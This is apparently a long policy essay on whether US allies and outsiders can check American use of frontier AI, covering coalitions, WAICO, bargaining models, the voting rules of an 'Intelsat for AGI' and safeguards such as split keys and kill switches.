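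China's experience shows that supply-chain pressure can work on the United States. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. After talks that autumn, China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to many more Chinese companies. But Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, unlike China, rely on American troops or intelligence for their defence. Before applying similar pressure, they would have to weigh the risk to that support as well as the loss of access to AI models.

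European governments have also given up some of their bargaining power. In June 2026, while the restrictions on Fable and Mythos were still in force, the European Union and several European countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI, according to Axios. They could have demanded reliable access to American models in return, but there is no public sign that they got it.

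The allies' markets give them leverage over companies, and through those companies some influence in Washington. American developers want European and Asian customers, so they have a commercial reason to lobby against bans. The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission's AI Office a legal right to request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, as RUSI points out, whereas Britain relies on voluntary agreements. A company that refused could face fines. But the Act covers products on the European market, so it does little about a model that an American agency uses in secret and nobody sells in Europe.

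Allies have sometimes used their combined market power successfully. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. European leaders discussed tariffs of their own and the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which lets the EU restrict American companies' access to its market. American share prices fell. Within days, Trump dropped the threat and announced the outline of a deal with the head of NATO. Investors and members of Congress may have influenced him as much as the Europeans did. Still, it was easier for the allies to stay united because the threat was public and aimed at fellow allies. Neither condition would hold for a secret AI operation against a country outside the bloc.

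Data and talent give allies less leverage. A government can restrict the export of its citizens' health records, for example, but developers have already trained on most of the public internet. Many leading researchers come from allied countries, and American developers would struggle without them. But a democracy cannot order its citizens to come home from California. The June order, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, also showed that the United States can bar these researchers from the models they work on. To attract them, an ally would have to offer good jobs and enough computing power.

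### Building a separate model

Abecassis and colleagues want the middle powers to provide those jobs by building frontier models together. If the project worked, a member could object to American conduct without losing its only source of advanced AI. In the calculation above, this would lower *C*, the loss from being cut off.

The six G7 countries other than the United States could together afford a leading cluster of chips. Abecassis and colleagues expect one to cost $20 billion in 2028, about 0.1% of the more than $20 trillion that the six countries produce each year. Individual countries will probably struggle to pay for it alone. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, roughly a tenth of the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2028, not counting the cluster. A partnership would also have to keep paying, because a frontier model from 2028 will be out of date by 2029.

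Chips are the bigger problem. In mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips in one cluster in Memphis, more than twice the total for all six countries in the chart by Abecassis and colleagues. The project is meant to end the partners' dependence on American models, but they would have to buy most of their new chips from Nvidia or another American designer, and the United States could refuse to license the sale.

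The supply chain gives the partners more leverage here than in a dispute over a single operation. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea belonged to the project, the United States would hesitate to deny it chips, because American chip production depends on those three countries. Their threat to withhold supplies would not have to work within days, since the cluster would take years to build. But the three governments would have to risk their own industries for a shared project, and Washington could offer any of them a better deal to stay out.

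To protect hospitals and power grids during a cut-off, the partners might need only a model good enough to find most of the flaws an attacker would find, even if it doesn't match the best American one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already meet part of that need. The security leaders who protested against the June order argued that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals, including Kimi 2.7, a freely available Chinese model. European ministries may be reluctant to trust a Chinese model with their defences, so a slightly weaker model of their own could still be worth having. It would be less useful against an attacker with the American frontier model, especially if a lead of a few months makes a large difference in cyberattacks.

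Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a partly encouraging precedent. European governments approved it in 2002 despite Pentagon lobbying against it, partly because the American military controlled GPS and could deny it to others. Galileo now works well, and Europe would keep its own signal if the United States restricted GPS. But Galileo didn't offer its first services until 2016. And in 2004 the Europeans agreed to change its signals so that the United States could jam Galileo in a war without jamming its own military signal.

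An AI partnership would have much less time, because a 14-year delay would leave it many generations behind. The members would also need to agree on where to put the data centre, since the host government could cut off the others, as the United States can now. If they succeeded, they would be less afraid of Washington but no better informed about what American agencies were doing with American models.

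## What happens to countries left outside the bloc?

Most of the world would be outside any likely bloc. Outsiders can't vote in the bloc or withdraw help from it, but they can respond in ways that affect everyone's safety.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Amodei argued in detail for a bloc that deliberately excludes rivals. He expects AI to soon be equivalent to a country of perhaps 100 million geniuses, whom a government could put to work on strategy, drones or intelligence. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

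Besides sharing chips and denying them to adversaries, the members would agree on compatible safety rules, help one another cope with job losses, and perhaps bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as bans on using fully autonomous weapons against its own people and on buying their personal data in bulk for surveillance. Amodei says American agencies can buy such data under current law, so the United States would have to change its rules to qualify.

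Amodei wants to make membership in the coalition attractive and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Countries less like the founding democracies could join later if they were ready to meet the coalition's standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain repressive.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the threat behind this plan is that the Chinese government could automate repression. It has already used facial recognition and communications surveillance on a huge scale in Xinjiang. If a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone had fixed them.

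Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a close race would tempt labs on both sides to skip safety work, and that safety talks with China would go best if America were far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in policies that would extend the American lead, though many independent researchers have documented the repression in Xinjiang.

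The risk of repression is a good reason to keep some technology from Beijing, but a much weaker reason to exclude Brazil. Amodei's safeguards also mainly protect the members' own citizens, so they would not stop a member from using AI to spy on people abroad.

### The critics

Ryan answers that a coalition would lack the verification and legitimacy it needs to manage the risks. Inspectors have to go where the dangerous work happens, which may be in a country the coalition has shut out. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. An engineered virus would spread to members and non-members alike, so Ryan wants the countries most exposed to such risks to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

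Ryan's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which cover rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspection may be harder for biology and software. Countries spent about a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that verification work should start early. But the same episode shows that one powerful democracy can block a universal agreement, so including everyone does not by itself restrain the strongest state.

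Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a different objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which criticised the "entente" strategy that Amodei had supported that month. Under this strategy, democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that backed them. Tegmark argued that nobody knows how to control AGI. He thought that both sides would lose if either built it, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt safety standards out of self-interest and build only "tool AI", which people can control.

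Tegmark's argument applies to anyone who builds AGI before learning to control it, including a body that every country belongs to, so it is more an objection to racing than to leaving countries out. Solving the control problem would answer most of his objection but would not affect Ryan's point about legitimacy.

Since at least October 2023, when its foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government has opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that no single country should monopolise AI, and he also criticised American export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*). China has an obvious interest in making these objections because it is the main target of those controls.

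Governments with less at stake in that rivalry have made similar complaints. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. That principle would rule out Chinese dominance as well as American dominance.

A bloc could share some of the benefits with outsiders, as MacAskill's Intelsat-style project would. But in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish economic growth from technological self-determination, a country's ability to shape the AI it uses. Cheap access to an American model might help a poor country grow but still leave it dependent. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use access to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests.

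### How exclusion can lead to harm

If a government outside the bloc learns that the members expect a two-year lead within a few years, it may respond in several ways, and each response can make the others more likely.

A country left outside the bloc may first fear an attack. The bloc might want better drones and cyber tools only for defence, but an outsider cannot easily tell, and Amodei's comparison with marines and swordsmen is unlikely to reassure it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a state would probably sabotage its rival's AI projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. No government is publicly known to have done this, so sabotage is the most speculative of the responses.

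The outsider may also race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must choose between safety and speed when developing a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A coalition that promises to contain whoever stays outside could make a small lead seem more decisive to the country that is behind.

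Anthropic would reply that tighter controls let the leader get so far ahead that it has time to be careful. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both arguments could be right if the leader slows down a little while the laggard takes more risks. The bloc also isn't the only cause of the race, since China announced in 2017, years before the main American chip controls, that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

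The evidence for theft and evasion is stronger. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them, a practice called distillation. Others rented restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres until an American rule of November 2026 required licences for much of that use. Some spying would happen even without a bloc, but labs would have less need to smuggle chips if they could buy them.

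An outsider can also turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Because these models free users from the threat of a cut-off, the June 2026 ban may have made them more attractive even to allies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that a total ban protects a technology in the short term but pushes those it shuts out to look for alternatives. However, users can remove any safeguards that open-weight models have. In one American government test, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

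Exclusion probably keeps the most capable systems from some dangerous users for a while, but pushes other users towards systems that nobody can supervise. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the capability. A year's delay may be very valuable if defenders use it to fix software, but it does little good if the bloc spends it extending its lead.

### Two kinds of membership

Countries outside the bloc can also build their own institutions. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Xinhua reported that by November China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, and that its foreign ministry counted 38 founding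 members.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the plan for WAICO, before the signing, with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They found that Western-led groups tend to admit countries that share certain values, accepting fewer members to stay cohesive. Under the plan, WAICO would admit any sovereign state without a political test, and its common principles would be vaguer so that more countries could join.

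Guey and colleagues scored each body's orientation by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. They also rated how broad its membership is and how much it emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and counted how many of five basic parts it has, such as a budget and voting rules.

| Body or agreement | Entry rule | Breadth (0 to 1) | Orientation | Development (0 to 2) | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
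|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |

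None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the full set got the top score for development, while six of the other seven did. This supports the complaint that rich countries have mostly written rules about risk and left the distribution of AI to the market. But Guey and four colleagues scored WAICO from China's own statements about it and did not test whether other researchers would assign the same scores. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

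They predicted that WAICO would attract developing countries. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), so this looks broadly right so far. They also predicted that WAICO would have few members in common with the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Western group founded in 2020. Brazil belongs to both, which suggests that some governments would rather not choose a side.

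WAICO is not yet an alternative source of frontier AI. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If all of them went to the other 37 founders, each country would get about 27 places a year. Outside countries that join may gain some skills and a larger voice, but they would still have to get their models from American or Chinese companies.

An American-led coalition that handed out chips would offer more than the Global Partnership did, so countries left out would miss out on more. Those the coalition turned away would then probably find WAICO more attractive.

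### When a leader gains by sharing with a rival

A leading country might do better to give a rival some technology in return for a promise not to race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager work out when such a bargain could hold without anyone to enforce it.

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each country decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will be. After each period's research, the country that is ahead can share some of what it knows.

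An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and α/2 to each side if both have it. The winner of the race gains τ in every later period, and the loser's payoff falls by κ.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both resume racing permanently. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

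In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. A payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now, so a payoff received every period is worth 20 times a single payoff. Sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, or about 9 in total. Winning the race rather than losing it raises that payoff by 5 per period, or about 100 in total.

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the bargain because it has a good chance of winning.
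- If it is two behind, both countries accept.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs only when the stakes are high. If they reduce κ to 1, losing harms the leader much less, and the leader never shares, however close the laggard is. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a bargain. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

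Paying a lagging country cash to stop racing can fail where sharing technology works. The gap grows once the country stops, and eventually the leading country can end the payments because the other is too far behind to race again. A lagging country that foresees this won't agree to stop. Sharing technology keeps it close enough to resume racing, so the leading country has a lasting reason to keep its word.

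Governments and companies plainly find ordinary AI very valuable, so a country that is far behind may keep developing it, while a leader with a large lead has less reason to offer that country anything. This counts against Anthropic's claim that a large lead would help talks with China. In the model, a very large lead can still help if accidents are harmful enough, because the leader then wants to stop the other country's research for safety reasons.

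The model makes strong assumptions. It includes only two countries, neither of which can attack or sabotage the other, and leaves out the effects on third countries. In the basic version each country can see what the other is doing, though Stafford and Trager find that some bargains survive when one side can hide its research or discoveries. The laggard also has to let the leader reach transformative AI first, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept if it believed the comparison with marines and swordsmen.

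In the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the outsiders won better terms because they could plausibly have gone ahead alone. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the bomb, several of which could have built one, refused to accept this without something in return. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the superpowers had added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology.

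About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, partly because the United States protects its allies. But some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. A frontier model may be harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than a nuclear programme, because its ability to find software flaws can be used to fix them or to exploit them.

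### Can the club grow?

Supporters of a bloc can reply that more countries could join later. NATO grew from 12 members to 32, and the first global trade agreement, signed by 23 countries in 1947, grew into the World Trade Organization, which has 166 members, including China. On this view, exclusion is a temporary penalty that gives outsiders a reason to meet the bloc's standards.

William Nordhaus tested a similar idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries benefit from each other's cuts in carbon emissions even if they make none themselves, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would keep a minimum domestic carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country would join if it expected the tariff to cost it $3 billion a year and membership to cost $2 billion.

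William Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions would join a climate club. Without a tariff on outsiders' goods, no club with serious emissions cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly all the regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff left many outside, because joining had become too expensive. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own.

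AI access differs from trade in several ways:

- A climate club gains from every new member, because each one cuts emissions. An AI club loses some of its lead whenever it admits another country, so its members may prefer to stop growing.
- A country that leaves a climate club can be hit with the tariff again. A bloc can cut off a service or stop selling chips, but it can't take back weights or knowledge that it has already shared.
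- Tariffs of a few per cent are a nuisance. Losing access to a technology that might decide wars could frighten a government into racing.
- Inspectors can check a carbon price fairly easily. They would find it much harder to show that a security agency is not using AI against dissidents.

Some types of government would also have to give up more than others to join. A democracy that already limits surveillance might have to change a few laws, while a ruler who depends on surveillance to stay in power might lose office by complying, and no plausible offer of chips would make up for that. So the coalition might attract Brazil or Indonesia, but the governments that worry Amodei most would probably stay outside until their politics changed.

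Existing members may also keep out a qualified country. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test to control exports that could help others build a bomb. The group now has 48 members and admits new ones by consensus. India applied in 2016, and China has opposed its entry because India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI bloc's published entry standards would be a stronger promise to admit new members if no single member could block a country that met them.

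### Would a universal body do better?

The alternative is an organisation open to every country from the start. It would have a better claim to legitimacy, and it could inspect Chinese laboratories if China agreed. But it would probably be slower.

Unanimous consent is difficult for a small bloc and much harder for a large one. If each government is 99% likely to accept a text and they decide independently, there is a 91% chance that all nine of MacAskill's founders accept it, but only a 14% chance that all 193 UN members do. Majority voting avoids this problem, but the countries that matter most can then stay out. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

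The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control ended in deadlock. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the efforts of 1944 to 1951. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own the most dangerous nuclear facilities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up the veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

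Countries have met often about AI but have reached few binding agreements. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive global framework. Only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important efforts. A small bloc can act faster in principle, although the G7 has not yet produced a binding agreement on AI access either.

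A universal body may also have to make concessions to authoritarian states. Russia began the process that led to the UN's convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted five years later, in December 2024. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence from other states about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected because some countries punish criticism of the government that severely. A state can refuse a request it believes is politically motivated, but two repressive governments could still help each other.

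Those drawbacks matter less for a narrow agreement on dangers that nearly every government fears, such as AI-designed viruses, than for rules on surveillance, where governments disagree about whether the practice is wrong. Even weak universal rules can be worth having. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, concedes that the non-proliferation regime failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but still calls the regime "one of the last points of stability".

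### Can a rival restrain the bloc?

A powerful outsider may be able to restrain the bloc in ways its members cannot. China has good reason to object if the United States misuses AI against Chinese interests, and it can withstand retaliation better than Britain or Japan can. Its restrictions on rare earths in 2025 helped persuade the United States to suspend an export rule, a clearer success than most allies have had.

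The talks of 2026 show some of this influence. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

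No ally is publicly known to have obtained a similar promise from Washington in 2026. Britain and Europe mainly sought to access or test American models, while China negotiated over how the United States would use them. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has announced a way to check it. The agreement may add little to Xi and President Biden's November 2024 affirmation that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

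A rival can also deter an attack without equally good AI. Suppose the bloc would gain 10 from attacking a rival and lose 100 if the rival struck back. The attack isn't worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is above 10%. China's nuclear weapons could therefore protect it even if its models were a year or two behind, unless AI made it possible to find and destroy nearly all of them. A small country without nuclear weapons has no comparable protection.

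A country's rivals sometimes expose what its allies have missed. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Americans confirmed this with their own satellite, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test. The warning worked because the Americans could check it. China would know little about what happened inside an American data centre, and if it accused the United States of running a secret AI operation, the claim would be harder to confirm and easier for Washington to dismiss.

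If Amodei's coalition succeeded completely, the bloc would be far ahead of China, the one country with both the motive and the means to resist it. China could then do less to restrain the bloc, and that job would fall mostly to the bloc's own members. Someone who expects the Chinese government to do much worse with the same power may still think that risk worth taking. A smaller lead would leave China more able to restrain the bloc, but would also leave more of the danger from a close race.

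However, a rival mainly protects itself. Beijing has little reason to defend American citizens against their own president, and it might tolerate American spying in Africa in return for freedom to spy in Asia. In 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union settled their differences over a treaty that would bar almost all other countries from having nuclear weapons. The United States and China could make a similar deal about AI, and countries outside both camps would then have two powerful states to worry about.

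## Could rules on membership and voting make a bloc a real check?

China and other rivals mainly protect themselves, so most outsiders would depend on the bloc's own rules. MacAskill's January 2026 Forethought proposal for a joint project of democracies sets out unusually concrete rules. The plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Its core idea is to give the allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further, but the numbers are specific enough to check.

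### Who would have the votes

Members would buy equity in the project, and votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. The remaining 23% would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

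Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

With 52%, the United States would win every simple majority vote alone. Whether it could also win a two-thirds vote alone depends on who buys the 23%. If countries bought all of it, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the 66.7% they need. If companies bought all of it, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds without any ally. It would also have 67.5% at the start, before anyone has bought the 23%, because unsold shares can't be voted.

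The 10% may not carry votes either. MacAskill would give board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Most countries in good standing would get a few hundredths of 1%, and even India would get only about 1%.

| Which shares carry votes | Total votes | US share | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
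| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the second case, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority if other countries bought just over 1% of the equity. In the third, they would have to buy just over 11%. A single purchase by a medium-sized country could therefore decide whether the United States needed other countries' votes.

Requiring six founders to agree is a much more dependable restraint. The United States would need five of the other eight, so any four of them could block it. But the other four Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence with Washington, would supply four of those five votes, and the United States would then have to persuade only one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

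In the model used earlier, with each founder 20% likely to back a misuse and ρ at 0.5, the founders' rule cuts the risk from 20% to about 10%. But if the misuse counted as a routine decision, the United States could approve it alone, and the risk would stay at 20%.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill's proposal ends with a plain-English draft treaty that omits several of the proposal's safeguards. A major decision needs two-thirds of the vote share but not the agreement of six founders. The draft has no provision for splitting the model's weights among the founders or for kill switches. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could also mean the United States.

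These are probably oversights in an informal draft. But an American negotiator would have good reason to leave them uncorrected, and the missing founders' rule would be particularly costly to the allies. The draft's list of major decisions covers:

- which company builds the AI, and whether a company gets the right to sell it
- limits on the values that developers train into the model, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person
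- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights
- whether to turn away a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- changes to the treaty, and enforcement of the project's agreements

If companies held the 23%, the United States could do all of these things alone, including rewriting the treaty.

### Would using AI against outsiders need a vote?

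The founders would vote on when to deploy a model, but the list does not cover how members use it afterwards. If the founders approved a new model for general use and an American agency then used it to rig an election in a country outside the bloc, as in the earlier example, nothing on the list would require the agency to ask the other founders first.

The draft gives some protection after the fact. Only countries in good standing would receive a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Changing votes in an election would clearly break that promise, but spying might not. Britain, one of the founders, has argued that international law contains no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France takes a stricter view.

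Enforcing the promise would be even harder. Enforcement is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States has at least 52%. If the United States were accused, the other members could not reach two-thirds even if they all agreed. A two-thirds rule that restrains the strongest member when it needs permission to act also protects it when the others want to punish it.

The other founders would also have to find out about the operation. MacAskill does not propose giving them the usage logs.

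### Split keys, scattered data centres and kill switches

The physical safeguards are meant to hold even if the United States ignores a vote. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan under another title, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method to split the encrypted weights among the founders.

Suppose three governments want to keep the number 7 secret but let any two of them recover it together. They choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and each government receives one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so two governments can recover the 7. A government with only one point learns nothing about the number, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the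 numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, and the secret number is the key that decrypts the weights. If six governments must cooperate, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine.

This would stop the United States from opening a stored model on its own. But the company that trained the model, which would probably be American, has the weights before anybody encrypts them. It could keep a copy, or a government could order it to. And once six founders unlock the model for ordinary use, their keys don't limit what each user does with it.

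Any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, so six allies could do it without the United States. This would break the voting rules, because those six could never reach two-thirds of the votes. But they would be technically able to keep using a model after Washington cut them off, as long as they had the encrypted file and enough chips. This is an advantage for the allies and a likely reason for the United States to object.

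Putting half the chips abroad would prevent the United States from seizing all of the project's computing power at once, but it could still run a copied model. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, and American companies already own most of the world's AI chips. Each foreign country hosting a data centre could also seize it. Spreading out a training run also slows it down. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

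The leaders of each founding member could use the kill switches in an emergency, such as an American attempt to take over the data centres after building AGI. The United States could get around a switch by first copying the weights to another site, or by having its own guards disconnect the switch. MacAskill admits that the United States may well reject the idea, and mentions a milder version from Lukas Finnveden in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States could then lose the other founders' chips in a takeover, but its own would keep running.

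*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that every participating nation be able to halt dangerous AI development and misuse around the world. But if any one leader can shut everything down, mistakes and blackmail become more likely. If each government had a 2% chance per year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17% a year with nine governments and 45% with 30.

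Belfield describes two hardware features that would be harder to evade, although their main purpose was to make smuggled chips useless. With multiparty control, chips start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. With remote enforcement, a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission, so cutting its cable turns it off, whereas cutting the cable to a kill switch leaves the chips running. But companies are still developing these features, and because American firms design most AI chips, the allies would have to inspect the designs for hidden ways around them.

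### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

The real Intelsat began in 1964 with an agreement among the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on estimated use of the satellites. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the American share as 61%. Newcomers could hold no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share just above half. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes and managed the system.

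The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but 14 important matters required its own votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members had not reached a decision after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with those three allies even if all of Europe objected. It could not hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum required 8.5 votes beyond its own.

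The 1964 wording was safer for the allies than MacAskill's. When a decision requires the largest member's votes plus a fixed number, that member always needs somebody else to agree. Under a two-thirds rule it could end up able to decide alone, because the total number of votes shrinks when companies buy shares. A treaty for AI could easily copy the 1964 wording, and an American refusal to accept it would suggest that the United States wanted to be able to act without its allies' agreement.

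The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, ended American control. Under its voting rules, reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. There were two ways to pass an important decision:

- at least four board members agreed and together had two-thirds of the votes
- all but three board members agreed, however few votes they had

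The United States therefore could not pass or block a decision alone. On a board of 20, any 17 members could overrule it. COMSAT also lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

The United States had agreed to this renegotiation in advance. In *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar explain that it promised new terms largely as a concession to Europe in return for a quick deal. Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system in place before the telephone company AT&T could build its own. The most important choice, the type of satellite, would come early, while the United States was still in charge. Everyone also expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway.

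With AI, the United States' lead might grow instead. MacAskill's draft would replace the first agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI made the United States much stronger, the allies would renegotiate from a far weaker position than Europe had in 1969. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a temporary first agreement, partly because the first AGI project might become something close to a world government. A deadline for talks would not help the allies much if the old terms stayed in force when the talks failed.

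Intelsat had this problem on a small scale. Its 1964 agreement set a target of January 1970 for the permanent terms but stayed in force until they were ready, which took three more years. An AI treaty could instead cut the American share to, say, 40% on a fixed date unless the members had agreed on something else. The United States would then have a reason to finish the talks, although it might not sign a treaty with that clause.

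### Belfield's partnership

Belfield proposed a looser arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for a joint training project. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield thinks Washington would reject any voting system in which it might be outvoted, so it would probably notify and consult the allies and then decide for itself.

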